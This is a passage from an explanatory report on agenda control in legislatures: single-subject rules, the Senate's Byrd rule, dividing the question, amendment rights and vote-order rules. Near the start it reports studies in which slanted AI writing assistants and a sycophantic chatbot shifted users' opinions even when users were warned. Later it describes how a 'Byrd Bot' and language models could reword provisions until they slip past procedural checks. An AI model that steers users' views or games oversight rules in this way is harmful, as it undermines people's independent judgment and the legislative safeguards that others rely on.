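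Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift in their attitudes, and that the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found something similar with a chatbot that took the user's side in personal problems. Labeling an ordinance as AI-assisted may therefore do little to protect the person drafting it from the AI's influence, though the label could still prompt other members to check the text.

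A writing assistant can also narrow the options people consider. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people accepted only ideas they agreed with, but could judge only the ideas the assistant showed them. A clerk could reject every suggestion she disliked and still end up with a draft shaped by the assistant, because she never saw the alternatives. In Kingsland, the fee resolution began as an offer from ChatGPT.

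These experiments used assistants with a strong, deliberate slant, so an ordinary chatbot would probably have less effect.

### When the vote counts

The groups' decisions in these studies had no practical consequences for participants. Endorsing a statement about the minimum wage, for example, did not raise anyone's taxes. The 2026 review of the Habermas Machine raises the question of whether people would still take part in good faith if the stakes were real, since the system relies on them to describe their opinions honestly.

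A single dishonest member can turn a clear winner into a majority cycle. In the example with five council members, suppose voter 1 falsely writes that she prefers a full clinic to the combined plan. The system would then predict that the combined plan loses to the clinic 3–2. The clinic still loses to the library, and the library still loses to the combined plan, so no option beats both of the others. The result would then depend on how the system breaks ties.

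None of these experiments had an AI system choose the order in which a human committee votes. Levine and Plott's laboratory committees voted under different agendas, but the researchers wrote those agendas themselves. If an AI system chose the same order and members voted the same way, the result should be the same. No experiment has tested whether members would question an order more or less if they knew that software had chosen it.

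## Do single-subject rules prevent harmful bundling?

A contract for the drafter's friend can pass as part of a popular flood plan even though it would lose a separate vote. Single-subject rules are meant to force that separate vote by limiting each bill or ballot measure to one subject. They are the main legal safeguard against bundling in the American states, and courts have used them to strike down some blatant combinations. But courts have never settled what counts as one subject, and there is little sign that the rules have changed how legislatures write bills.

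### An old rule with a wide reach

Gilbert traces single-subject rules to 98 BC, when Rome banned laws made up of unrelated provisions because lawmakers had learned to tie unpopular measures to popular ones. In 1702 Queen Anne told the governor of New Jersey not to mix unrelated matters in one act, and in 1844 New Jersey became the first state to adopt a general single-subject rule. Forty-three states now have some version of the rule, though in Arkansas and Mississippi it covers only bills that allocate public money.

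Most of these states also require a bill's title to state its subject. That requirement began with a fraud in Georgia, where the legislature passed "An Act for the Payment of the late State Troops" in 1795. The act transferred vast tracts of public land to private companies, and many politicians profited. Anyone who read only the title would have missed the land transfer, just as a member of Congress who reads only the summary of an amendment can miss what it does.

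According to *The Single-Subject Rule* (Briffault, 2019), courts most often say the rule is meant to stop logrolls and riders. They also hope that shorter, more focused bills will be easier for legislators and the public to understand. Some courts add that the rule protects the governor's veto, because a governor who can only sign or reject a whole bill faces the same forced choice as a legislator.

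Congress has no single-subject rule. The state rules cover acts of state legislatures, so a city council like Kingsland's would generally need its own rule. Twenty-four states let citizens put proposed laws on the ballot, and 18 of them apply the rule to those initiatives too. Switzerland's constitution has a similar requirement, called unity of subject matter, for popular initiatives that would amend it. The Swiss parliament decides before the vote whether an initiative complies.

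### How wide is a subject?

Almost any two measures share a subject if it is defined broadly enough. The footbridge and the playground, for example, are both public works. Briffault quotes an 1895 Pennsylvania ruling that "no two subjects are so wide apart" that they can't be brought together from a distant enough viewpoint. A narrow enough definition also splits almost any measure into several subjects, so a library's opening hours and its budget would count as separate.

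The table shows some of the subjects that state supreme courts have accepted or rejected.

| Accepted as a single subject | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Land (Alaska) | Municipalities (Pennsylvania) |
| Education (Kansas) | Regulating corporations in general (Maryland) |
| Operations of state government (Minnesota) | Governmental matters (Illinois) |
| Civil action (Alaska) | Tort and other civil actions (Ohio) |

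The last row describes two similar laws. Alaska's court upheld a package of limits on lawsuits that included caps on damages and partial immunity for hospitals. Ohio's court struck down a comparable package, and so did Oklahoma's.

Many courts ask whether the parts of a bill are "germane", or relevant, to one another, rather than defining "subject" directly. This test is hardly more precise. Missouri's Supreme Court upheld a law that combined money for emergency medical services with a ban on a form of development financing in flood plains, reasoning that the ban would reduce the need for emergency services. The same court rejected combining rules on long-term care with a power to police nursing homes' advertising, although those topics seem more closely related.

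Some single-subject cases are easy to decide. In 2016 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court struck down a law that dealt with scrap metal theft and also let gun owners' organisations and others sue over local gun regulations. The law's defenders could argue only that both parts amended the state's criminal code.

It is harder to judge whether provisions share a subject when the link between them is money, because money can connect almost anything. In 2011 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a law that raised several taxes, legalised video gambling, allowed heavier trucks on the roads and ordered a study of how the lottery affects families. The court reasoned that all these provisions related to funding a large building programme. The gambling would raise money for it, the higher weight limits made up for higher vehicle fees, and the study responded to an expansion of the lottery. Briffault finds this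 plausible, though other scholars do not. He is less convinced by a 2016 ruling that let Ohio's legislature put prison sales and new rules on private prisons in the state budget. By that reasoning, any law that affects the state's finances could go in the same bill.

Most courts say they give the legislature the benefit of the doubt. Pennsylvania's court has described upholding laws whenever it "can fashion a single, over-arching topic" that loosely covers the contents. Deference shows respect for elected lawmakers and saves judges from defining a subject, but it also weakens a rule meant to restrain those lawmakers.

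A legal subject can therefore contain many separate policy questions. Utah's court upheld an education law that combined 14 earlier bills and covered topics including school funding, charter schools, teachers' pay and several pilot programmes. In Ali and colleagues' model, three issues are usually enough for a setter who can keep revising her proposals to get everything she wants, so limiting her to "education" would barely constrain her.

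### Riders, deals and voters who can't bargain

Older rulings often treated logrolling as the main danger. In 1870 Michigan's chief justice, Thomas Cooley, wrote an opinion striking down an act that paid for three state roads. He argued that combining the roads encouraged the supporters of each to join forces when perhaps none could pass separately. The footbridge and the playground passed through the same kind of trade.

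Gilbert thinks the courts have targeted the wrong kind of bundling. A logroll comes from an exchange and leaves a majority of legislators better off, though it may badly hurt a minority. A rider comes from someone's control over procedure and leaves a majority worse off. Gilbert accepts that either can be good or bad for society, but he doubts that judges can tell the good ones from the bad in each case, so he would have them allow all logrolls and strike down all riders.

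Gilbert's claim about majorities holds for a single deal, but several deals together can leave everyone worse off, as in Riker and Brams's example. So the case for allowing logrolls depends on his judgement that they usually do more good than harm, which theory supports only under strong assumptions. He has another argument that doesn't depend on that judgement. If a strict rule pushed the footbridge and the playground into separate bills, the sponsors could still promise to vote for each other's bills, but nobody reading either bill would see the deal.

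Gilbert's test for a challenged law works like this:

1. The judge divides the law into components, keeping together any provisions that function together.
2. For each component, she asks whether a majority would have voted for it separately, assuming that all legislators kept their promises to one another.
3. If the answer is no for any component, it is a rider and the law breaks the rule.
4. She also checks that the title gives notice of what the law contains.

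*Chaos, Direct Democracy, and the Single Subject Rule* (Cooter and Gilbert, 2006) recommends a stricter approach for ballot initiatives. Hundreds of thousands of voters can't negotiate, so a bundle on the ballot doesn't reflect a deal among them. They also can't amend the bundle to remove a rider. If they reject the whole measure, a sponsor who mainly wanted the rider has no reason to bring back the popular part. Cooter and Gilbert also worry that bundles expose voters to majority cycles. They would limit each initiative to one dimension of choice, where the median voter's favourite usually wins.

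To do this, they define a subject by voters' preferences instead of by topic. The 2010 version of their theory relies on whether those preferences are separable, meaning that a voter's view of one measure doesn't depend on whether another passes. Under this test, measures that most voters can judge independently should get separate votes, while measures that make sense only together can share one.

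Suppose a three-member legislature considers a bill called "An Act relating to floods". The bill would build a levee and charge riverside homeowners for it, create a riverside path in member 1's district, and open a flood museum in member 2's. The drafter has also added a clause requiring the state to buy all its sandbags from one named firm. Members 1 and 2 have agreed to support each other's projects. In the last column, the same package is a ballot initiative, and the voters in each district share their member's views.

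| Part | Vote on its merits | Vote if members keep their promises | Gilbert's test | Cooter and Gilbert's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levee and charge | 3–0 | 3–0 | Allowed | One question |
| Path | 1–2 | 2–1 | Allowed, as part of a logroll | Separate question |
| Museum | 1–2 | 2–1 | Allowed, as part of a logroll | Separate question |
| Sandbag contract | 0–3 | 0–3 | Rider, so the bill fails | Separate question |

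Voters who want the levee may support the charge only if the levee gets built, so those two belong together. Voters can judge the other three parts independently, and all three would lose.

A judge who looked only at topics might reach a worse result than either test would give. If she accepted "floods" as the subject, she would uphold everything. If she insisted on "flood defence", she would object to the path and the museum but probably keep the sandbag contract, the only part nobody wants.

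Courts often remove only the offending part, but Gilbert advises judges to be cautious about doing so. If a judge struck out only the museum, member 1 would keep her path and member 2 would get nothing for her vote. Removing the sandbag contract is less of a concern because no member gave up anything to get it.

Briffault's main objection to Gilbert's test is that judges may not be able to tell a rider from a logroll. Suppose the sandbag factory is in member 3's district, and the bill's sponsor believed she was one vote short. She might have accepted the contract to win member 3's support. The contract would then be part of a deal, even if she turned out not to need the vote. The bill's wording would be the same either way. Gilbert concedes that judges would have to do some guessing, but argues that their guesses would usually be educated and that their rulings would be no less predictable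 than current ones.

Separability is easier to check, at least in principle, because pollsters can ask people whether they would still support the charge without the levee. But a drafter can connect two proposals on purpose. If the levee charge also pays for the museum, a voter's opinion of the museum may well depend on whether the charge passes.

### What happens when people sue

Lawsuits under these rules are common. Briffault cites a count of 102 cases in 2016. Gilbert found that Louisiana's courts dealt with more than 300 challenges over a century and a half, and that courts in Georgia and Kentucky together resolved almost 500 disputes. His search method probably inflated the wider totals, because it included some cases that only mentioned the rule and counted some disputes twice.

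For a long time, single-subject challenges rarely succeeded. Maryland's highest court noted in 1990 that it had found only two violations in 139 years, and a Minnesota court noted in 2005 that the state's courts had found five in 148 years. These counts don't give a success rate because they don't include the number of challenges. Several states, including Illinois, Missouri, Ohio and Pennsylvania, have become stricter in recent decades.

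Judges' politics seem to affect the outcome. Briffault reports that Gilbert's later study, *Does Law Matter?* (2011), found a "consistent, statistically significant relationship" between judges' ideology and their votes, especially when a case touched on fundamental values. But the rule is not completely arbitrary, since students in the same study who counted the subjects in the disputed measures frequently agreed with the judges. Briffault, citing John Matsusaka and Richard Hasen's *Aggressive Enforcement of the Single Subject Rule* (2010), warns that stricter enforcement would make the inconsistency worse. If so, a state that enforced its rule more strictly might shift some power from the people who assemble bills to judges with their own political preferences.

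A ruling often only delays a policy. In 2013 Oklahoma's Supreme Court struck down a 90-section law on lawsuits. The governor called a special session, and the legislature passed 23 separate bills taken from it. Missouri's legislature passed a new ban on higher local minimum wages after a court threw out an earlier one contained in a law on community improvement districts. The rule worked in both states in the sense that the measures got their own votes, but those votes also suggest that the measures could pass without a bundle. A provision that never returned after a court removed it would be better evidence that the rule had stopped a rider.

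Striking down a whole law can also do harm, because it voids provisions regardless of their merits. In 1999 the Illinois Supreme Court dismissed a gunrunning charge because the law behind it, the Safe Neighborhoods Law, combined measures against crime with rules for private welfare providers.

Frequent enforcement of single-subject rules hasn't obviously changed legislators' habits. Oklahoma's Supreme Court has struck down laws more readily than most, and in 2010 it complained that it was "growing weary of admonishing the Legislature". Legislators may have little to lose by bundling. If nobody sues, the whole bundle stays in force, and if a court removes only the extra provision, the rest of the law survives. The rules may still discourage legislators from drafting some riders, but that effect wouldn't appear in court records.

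Briffault concludes that the rule has admirable aims but that courts have found it almost impossible to apply consistently. The record supports him on complex laws, where judges disagree about the same kinds of packages. The rule has fared better against crude combinations, such as scrap metal with gun lawsuits, which courts can recognise without a theory of what counts as one subject.

### The Senate's filter for budget bills

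The US Senate has a narrower rule that works much faster. Most bills need the support of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Budget reconciliation is a special procedure that lets a bill on taxes, spending or the debt limit pass with a simple majority, which gives legislators a reason to add other policies to it. To prevent this, the Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd, bars "extraneous" provisions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025), a provision is extraneous if it meets any of several definitions, including that it doesn't change spending or revenue, or that its effect on the budget is merely incidental to its other effects.

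The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on the chamber's rules, reviews the text before the vote. If a senator objects to an extraneous provision, it is removed unless 60 senators vote to keep it, and the rest of the bill can go ahead. This avoids two problems with the state rules, because senators learn about a violation before the bill becomes law and one improper clause doesn't make the others fail.

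However, the Byrd rule doesn't limit how many budget items one bill can combine. A bill can cut taxes, pay for border agents and change farm subsidies, and senators have to accept or reject the final package. The rule keeps out some riders but doesn't prevent logrolling over money.

The Byrd rule came into play in 2026, when Republicans used reconciliation for a bill with nearly $70 billion for immigration enforcement. Roll Call's *Partisan blame game falls on the Senate parliamentarian … again* (2026) reports that the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, advised that $1 billion in Secret Service funding connected to a proposed White House ballroom would break the rule. A provision can therefore break the rule even if it spends a lot of money. *Senate Parliamentarian Advises Byrd Rule Violations*, a press release from the Senate Budget Committee's Democrats, says that other provisions in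 the bill would also need 60 votes.

President Trump called for MacDonough's dismissal. The Republican majority leader, John Thune, defended her and said her rulings "break both ways". She can only advise, so senators may ignore her, and majority leaders have replaced parliamentarians before. The rule therefore depends on the majority being willing to accept advice it dislikes.

### Passing the filter without changing the goal

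A majority can also satisfy a rule like this by choosing how to measure the bill. The Byrd rule bars reconciliation bills from increasing the deficit beyond the years the budget covers, but the Manhattan Institute's *A Better Byrd Rule* points out that the rule doesn't specify the baseline for measuring an increase. Suppose a tax cut that costs $100 billion a year is about to expire. Extending it would cost $100 billion a year measured against current law, under which the cut ends, but nothing measured against current policy, under which people already pay the lower tax. In 2025 the Republican budget chair chose the current-policy baseline, and Republicans voted down Democrats' attempt to get the parliamentarian's opinion.

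Legislators can also get a provision past such a rule by rewording it. In 2025 the House put a ten-year ban on state AI laws in its reconciliation bill. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, this was clearly incompatible with the Byrd rule. Senate Republicans then turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money, and PYMNTS reports that the parliamentarian let the provision stay in the bill, though the Senate later voted to remove it. The rewording weakened the ban somewhat, since a state could keep its AI laws by giving up the money. A rule that restricts a provision's form can therefore weaken the provision even when it fails to keep it out of the bill.

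In January 2026 House Republicans announced a tool meant to make this kind of rewriting easier. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) reports that the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, developed the "Byrd Bot" and used it to help prepare a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts. According to a summary of the plan, the tool would "generate compliant legislative text and preempt Democrat challenges".

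According to Deseret News, the committee trained the tool on "thousands of Byrd Rule documents". MacDonough had ruled several of the plan's policies out of the previous summer's tax bill. Jodey Arrington, who chairs the House Budget Committee, said the tool would run scenarios based on historical data, help members write provisions more likely to pass, and prepare them to argue with the parliamentarian. A Boston Globe report quoted in *Congressional Lawyers Buried Under AI-Generated Legislation* (Charles, 2026) says the tool tests ideas against the rule and suggests changes to the text.

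The Republicans have not said exactly how the bot works, but a tool like this could follow a simple loop:

1. A member describes the policy she wants.
2. A language model writes many versions of it.
3. The tool compares each version with past rulings and estimates how likely the parliamentarian is to accept it.
4. The model rewrites the most promising versions, and the process repeats.

For example, a ban on a type of permit changes neither spending nor revenue. The model might instead suggest a fee of $10 million per permit. The fee could count as a revenue measure, although almost nobody would pay it and the effect would be close to a ban. The parliamentarian would then have to decide whether the revenue was merely incidental, which takes more judgement than checking whether a clause mentions money.

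Searching through many versions also turns up wordings that the predictor wrongly approves. Suppose the parliamentarian would accept only 10 of 1,000 possible wordings. If the tool recognises 90% of the acceptable ones and wrongly approves 5% of the others, it will approve 9 good wordings and about 50 bad ones. A wording that the tool approves then has about a 15% chance of being acceptable, which is far better than the 1% chance of a wording picked at random but far below what the tool's apparent accuracy might suggest. If the member can try five of the wordings the tool approves, there is a more than 50% chance that at least one is acceptable. So the parliamentarian's willingness to look at revised text matters as much as the tool's accuracy.

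It is unclear whether the Byrd Bot has made any difference. No published test compares its predictions with the parliamentarian's advice, and no provision is known to have survived because of it. MacDonough was still ruling out Republican provisions months after the announcement, but it is unclear whether anyone had run them through the bot. Arrington himself said that "the human element" is something "you can't model completely".

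Drafters using AI could more easily get bundled laws past deferential state courts. If a court upholds a law whenever it can find some overarching topic, drafters have a reason to supply one. A language model could suggest dozens of titles, statements of purpose and financial links that make unrelated provisions look connected. The Missouri argument about flood plains and ambulances shows how little connection a court may need.

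### The same tools for the other side

Opponents of a bill can use the same past rulings to look for violations. In the 2026 press release, Senate Democrats said they were prepared to examine every line. A model could do a first pass by estimating each clause's effect on the budget, finding similar clauses that earlier parliamentarians had considered, and listing the arguments on both sides. Opponents have one advantage, because they only need to find a single clause that fails, while the drafter needs every clause to pass.

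Under a state single-subject rule, software could divide a bill into components and check which ones refer to or depend on one another. It could also compare the contents with the title and identify who benefits. In the flood bill, the sandbag clause would stand out because it names one firm, nothing else in the bill depends on it, and nothing in the title suggests an exclusive contract. The timing of a clause would be another clue. Briffault notes that judges are often suspicious of provisions added at the last minute, although many legislatures have such short sessions that late changes are normal.

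None of these clues would prove that the clause was a rider. Gilbert's test also requires an estimate of how members would have voted on it separately. Language models can predict some votes on whole proposals, but his test concerns individual clauses and promises that members may have made in private. A judge or a clerk could use a prediction to decide which clauses to ask about, but it would be a poor reason to strike one down.

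Consistency is a more realistic goal. A court could ask the same written questions about every bill and use software to find earlier cases with similar combinations. Oklahoma's court, for example, accepted four turnpike projects after rejecting three other projects financed together. A search might reveal such a difference, and the court might then have to explain it. But a model trained to imitate past rulings would also learn their inconsistencies, including any that came from judges' politics.

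Citizens and minority members need access to the checker to trust its results, but drafters with the same access could revise a bill until the checker found nothing wrong. Human reviewers would still have to ask what a clause is for, which takes time. Some state constitutions already require a waiting period before the vote on a bill, which gives opponents a chance to examine the final text.

Even a perfectly enforced single-subject rule would not limit an agenda setter's other powers. The library director's take-it-or-leave-it budget request, for example, has only one subject, so it would comply with even the strictest rule.

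## Which other voting rules weaken an agenda setter?

Other voting rules can limit powers that a single-subject rule does not, or address bundling more directly by letting members vote separately on the parts of a package. But some of these rules give the agenda setter's power to someone else, and two natural remedies, larger majorities and firm deadlines, can fail or backfire.

### Separate votes

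The simplest remedy for bundling is to divide the question, so that members vote on each part of a proposal separately. Some bodies let a single member demand this, while others require a majority to agree. The table applies both rules to packages from earlier examples, assuming that members look ahead and don't keep any deals with each other once the votes are separate.

| Package | If one member can demand separate votes | If a majority must agree to separate votes |
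|---|---|---|
| Flood plan with the friend's contract | Plan passes, contract fails | Plan passes, contract fails |
| Cheap footbridge and playground | Both fail | Both pass |
| Expensive footbridge and playground | Both fail | Both pass |
| Cycle lane, library hours and trees | All pass | All fail |

When a majority must agree to a split, the contract still fails, because all three members gain from dropping it. The footbridge and playground survive, because their two sponsors vote against splitting them. The rule stops riders and allows logrolls, roughly as Gilbert wanted judges to do, without anyone having to define a subject. But it protects the wasteful deal as well as the worthwhile one. It also lets the three popular measures fail together, because three of the five members prefer none of them to all three.

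Dividing a question can also separate parts that depend on each other. If members vote separately on a levee and the charge that pays for it, they may approve the levee and reject the charge. So somebody has to decide which parts would still work if the others were rejected.

In Canada's House of Commons, Standing Order 69.1, adopted in 2017, lets the Speaker divide the vote on a government bill that links unrelated matters. The Speaker groups the clauses by theme, and members hold a single debate but vote on each group separately at second and third reading. The rule doesn't apply to a bill that mainly implements the budget and contains only measures announced with the budget. A government can therefore keep a large package together by announcing all of it on budget day.

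### Striking out a clause

Members can also break up a bundle by moving to delete part of it. The US Senate removed the proposed ban on state AI laws this way in 2025, after other safeguards had failed to stop it.

The House had passed the ban as part of a budget bill, by 215 votes to 214. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known the ban was in it and would have voted no if she had. On 22 June, the parliamentarian accepted the Senate's rewritten version, which Senator Ted Cruz had tied to federal broadband money, according to Mintz's *Senate Parliamentarian Approves Ted Cruz’s Rewritten 10-Year State AI Law Moratorium*.

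Axios (2025) reports that some Republican senators thought their states had valuable AI regulations, and also objected to the new wording because it put popular internet grants at risk. Inside Privacy reports that one of them, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, agreed with Cruz to shorten the ban to five years and exempt certain state laws. That deal collapsed during the "vote-a-rama", a long session in which senators offer one amendment after another to a budget bill. Blackburn then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell and others in moving to strike the ban, and the Senate agreed by 99 to 1.

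Later that day the Senate passed the whole bill 51–50, with the vice president breaking the tie. If the bill had still included the ban, a Republican who wanted the tax cuts but opposed the ban would have had to accept both or reject both.

The 99–1 vote probably exaggerates how unpopular the ban was. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it, so Cruz must have voted to strike his own provision. Once a clause is sure to lose, its supporters gain little by voting to keep it. The amendment to remove the ban needed only a simple majority, so if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus supported the amendment, only four of the 53 Republicans had to join them.

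An item veto lets someone outside the legislature delete parts of a bill. Most American state governors have one for spending bills. A governor could use it to remove the friend's contract from the flood plan. But she could also approve the cheap footbridge and veto the playground, so that voter 1 would gain 5 and voter 2 would lose 1. If voter 2 expected that, she wouldn't make the deal.

The item veto can also turn the governor into another agenda setter. In 2023 Wisconsin's legislators approved a yearly increase in school districts' revenue limits for two years. The governor, Tony Evers, extended it to the year 2425 by deleting words, digits and a hyphen from the state budget. The state's Supreme Court upheld the veto in 2025.

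### Amendments from the floor

The right to amend also limits a sole drafter, because members can add the option she left out. In the library example, members can amend the director's budget from $79,000 down to the $50,000 that the median member prefers. This works only if members have a real opportunity to propose amendments.

Members of the US House can rarely offer amendments freely, because the majority party's leaders largely control what the Rules Committee lets through. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Don’t Pop Corks Too Soon on House’s Open Amendment Process* reports that the House went without an open amendment process after 26 May 2016. In 2023 it considered a bill on the Strategic Petroleum Reserve under a "modified open rule". The centre welcomed this but did not treat it as a return to normal.

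Leaders have reasons for restricting amendments besides protecting their own proposals. After reforms in the 1970s let more members take part in floor debate, the House became disorderly and got less done, and the minority used amendments to delay bills. AI-written amendments could make this worse. Limiting how many amendments each member can offer would help, but members would then have to choose which parts of a long bill to challenge.

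Leaders may allow more amendments when they are short of votes. Jenkins, Monroe and Provins (2023), in *The best system is to have one party govern*, tested this with whip counts, which are party leaders' tallies of how their members plan to vote. They assumed that leaders who took a count on a bill were less certain of winning, so the minority party could demand something in return for its votes.

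On bills with whip counts, more amendments that most minority members supported came to a vote and failed, and more amendments passed despite opposition from most majority members. These patterns fit the idea that the minority bargains for a chance to amend, though controversial bills may also attract more amendments for other reasons. If the bargaining explanation is right, amendments protect members least when the majority is united and its leaders need no outside help.

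The vote-a-rama gives senators a more dependable chance to propose changes, but most of their amendments fail. When the Daily Caller News Foundation reported on the 2025 session, the Senate had held at least 45 votes, a record, and had passed only Blackburn's amendment.

### An order that nobody chooses

A rule that fixes the order of votes in advance stops a chair from choosing the order that suits them. *Agendas in legislative decision-making* (Horan, 2021) describes several such rules. In the US Congress, members vote on an amendment before the proposal it would change, and before any later amendment to the same proposal. Germany's Bundesrat starts with the proposal that departs furthest from the status quo. The Swiss parliament starts with the two proposals that are most alike and works towards those that differ most.

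Each rule still favours some options over others. Horan assumes that members look ahead, and says that an agenda marginalises an option if it can win only by being the Condorcet winner. When there are three or more options, the amendment procedure marginalises the last one and the successive procedure marginalises the last two.

This matters because many legislatures put the status quo last. Under the amendment procedure, the status quo survives only if a majority prefers it to every version of the bill on the list. A drafter who wants any change at all can therefore add several versions, since only one has to beat the status quo. With sincere voters, being last can instead be an advantage, as it was for the empty plot when the council first voted between the clinic and the library.

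In some cases, voting part by part marginalises no outcome. Suppose a club votes on two new bylaws, one after the other. It can adopt both, only the first, only the second, or neither. Each outcome can win by beating just two of the other three, so none has to be the Condorcet winner.

Horan also proves that some tricks can't work on members who look ahead. If an option would lose to every other option in a head-to-head vote, adding it to the list never changes the result, so a drafter gains nothing from a hopeless decoy. In a large class of agendas, which Horan calls simple, winning more support also never makes the winning option lose. An agenda is simple if it meets two conditions:

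- The next question depends only on which options remain, and not on how the group reached that point.
- Once members start choosing among some of the options, they settle that choice before they put any of the others at risk.

Outside this class, a winning option can lose the overall vote because it gains enough support to beat one more rival, as Horan shows in an example with five options.

No agenda can treat more than two options equally. In the vacant plot example, the clinic, the library and the empty plot each beat one rival and lose to the other by 2–1, so the members' preferences don't favor any one of them. One still has to win, and which one depends on where each is placed in the agenda.

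Drawing the order by lot stops anyone from choosing who gets that advantage, though it doesn't remove the advantage itself. A chair who has used software to find a winning order can no longer impose it. In the four-policy example, the setter could get x under a fixed agenda by proposing x first and y second. If she files the same two proposals and a lot decides their order, she gets x half the time. The other half of the time, y comes first and the members keep z, her least favourite. She could avoid that risk by filing only y, which would pass, but she likes y less than x.

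The draw should come after the deadline for proposals, because drafters who know the order before they write can fit their proposals to it. The draw can't hurt a Condorcet winner under the amendment procedure, but it can under the successive procedure with sincere voters. In the earlier example with options X, Y and Z, the Condorcet winner X would lose in one draw out of three. Drawing lots also gives up the benefit of the Italian Senate's rule, which leads sincere voters to the Condorcet winner when they are choosing a single number.

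Members don't need to choose an order of votes if they rank all the options on one ballot. A computer then compares every pair and picks the option that beats each of the others, called the Condorcet winner, if there is one. If there isn't, the group needs a tie-breaker, such as drawing lots. Ranking works well for five options but badly for the flying club's 300 fleets, because few people could rank that many carefully.

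Ranked ballots also give power to whoever chooses the counting method. In the earlier example of five council members, the library with a weekly clinic is the Condorcet winner, but only one member ranks it first. A method that eliminates the option with the fewest first choices would remove it, and the plain library would win. A group should therefore agree on the counting method before it sees the options. The group also needs a way for members to add options.

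### Requiring a larger majority

A higher voting threshold can restrain a drafter when the group is deciding a single number. Suppose five members want library budgets of $30,000, $40,000, $50,000, $70,000 and $90,000. The default is $20,000, and the director, who drafts the proposal, wants $100,000. If she needs three votes, she has to win over the member who wants $50,000, who would accept just under $80,000 rather than keep the default. If she needs four, she also has to win over the member who wants $40,000, who would accept no more than just under $60,000. But requiring four votes also lets any two members block a change that the other three want.

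The threshold offers much less protection if the setter can share out money over several rounds. In each round, she can take everything from the members whose votes she doesn't need. Ali and colleagues prove that if a proposal needs q votes from n members, and q is less than n, then n ÷ (n − q) rounds, rounded up, are enough for her to get everything. For a council of nine:

| Votes required | Members she can do without | Rounds that are enough |
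|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 9 | 0 | No number guarantees it |

Even requiring eight votes out of nine only slows the setter down. Unanimity works because it gives every member a veto. If only one member had a veto, that member could protect her own district's grant and block changes that everyone else wanted, but the setter could still take the other districts' grants.

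### Keeping the question open

The setter in the four-policy example needed a final round to move the group from z to w. Daniel Diermeier and Pohan Fong (2011) and Vincent Anesi and Daniel Seidmann (2014) studied what happens without a final round.

In Anesi and Seidmann's version, only the setter makes proposals, and the process ends when she proposes to keep the current policy or when members reject a proposal. Ali and colleagues apply this to the four policies, which the setter ranks w, x, y, z:

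| In force now | Final policy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| w | w | The setter has her favourite, so she stops |
| x | w | A majority prefers w to x |
| y | y | Members refuse x because it would lead to w, and a majority prefers y to w |
| z | y | A majority prefers y to z, and members know that y will last |

The agenda setter's freedom to keep making proposals weakens her. She would always want to go on from x to w, so she can't credibly promise to stop at x. With a deadline, she could offer x in the last round, and members could be sure it was final.

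In general, the policies that can last form a "stable set", in game theory terms. The setter and a majority never both prefer one policy in the set to another in the set. For every policy outside the set, there is one inside that both the setter and a majority prefer. Here the stable set is w and y. If the default is outside the set, the setter gets her favourite among the policies in the set that a majority prefers to the default.

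A legislature can't use this remedy for a budget that must pass by a certain date, and people can't plan around a policy that may always change. Ali and colleagues note that the endless process can also represent one with a small chance of ending after each round. A council could therefore try ending its discussions at random, but it would have to do so without warning, because even a few rounds' notice can restore the setter's power.

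### Can any procedure be safe?

In *No Way Out*, Anesi and Yu (2025) asked whether a committee can protect itself from two kinds of manipulation at once: agenda control and capture by a special interest. They define capture broadly, as any influence that makes the committee more likely to choose the policy a group wants.

In this model, a committee chooses one policy in each period, indefinitely. Members are unsure how well the policies work. Trying a policy can change their opinions of that policy but not of the others, and how a member ranks two policies depends only on opinions of those two. The committee makes each choice through a series of majority votes, each between two alternatives, and members look ahead to later votes within that series.

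Anesi and Yu call a committee agenda-independent if changing the agenda can never change its choices. This requires a Condorcet winner in every period, whatever members have learned. They prove that lobbying such a committee never backfires. If a group gets its policy chosen more often in some periods, then by any later date the committee will have used that policy at least as often, in a probabilistic sense, as it would have without the lobbying.

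Suppose a council tries one library service each year for three years. Without lobbying, it would choose Sunday opening in the first year and a mobile library in the second and third. A lobby that wants the mobile library persuades the council to choose it in the first year instead.

1. Sunday opening was the Condorcet winner at the start, so a majority preferred it to every other service.
2. Trying the mobile library changes members' opinions only of the mobile library. Sunday opening still beats everything else, so the council must choose one of these two services in the second year.
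3. If it chooses the mobile library again, the lobby already has the two years it would have had anyway.
4. If it chooses Sunday opening, the council has tried each service once by the third year, just as it would have without the lobby. Members therefore have the same opinions and choose the mobile library, so the lobby again gets two years.

Without a Condorcet winner, step 2 can fail. Anesi and Yu give an example with three members, a safe policy and two risky ones, R and S. Without lobbying, the committee tries R, is disappointed, and then uses S in every later period. Suppose a lobby for S gets the committee to start with S instead. After seeing the results, one member turns against S, and a majority now prefers the safe policy. The committee never tries S again, so the lobby gets S for one period instead of nearly all of them.

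Anesi and Yu conclude that every committee of this kind is open to at least one form of manipulation. This holds even if the committee uses only the amendment procedure or only the successive procedure, and they extend the result to other voting thresholds. The result shows that influence never backfires in an agenda-independent committee, but it doesn't establish how easy that influence is to get or whether the policy is bad. For example, residents who persuaded the council to try a mobile library would also count as a special interest.

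The result also gives a committee no reason to tolerate agenda control as a defence against lobbyists. In the example with R and S, a lobby might hold back for fear of making things worse, but a chair could get any of the three policies in the first period just by changing the agenda.

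## What does it take for people to stay in charge of the agenda?

Voting rules can limit agenda control, but someone still has to decide which proposals come up and in what form. When an AI system makes most of these decisions, a person usually approves the result, but a chair can approve an agenda without having made any of the choices in it. Human agenda ownership requires more than approval. Identifiable people must choose what the group votes on, in what order and in what package, be able to change those choices, and answer for them.

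### Approval without ownership

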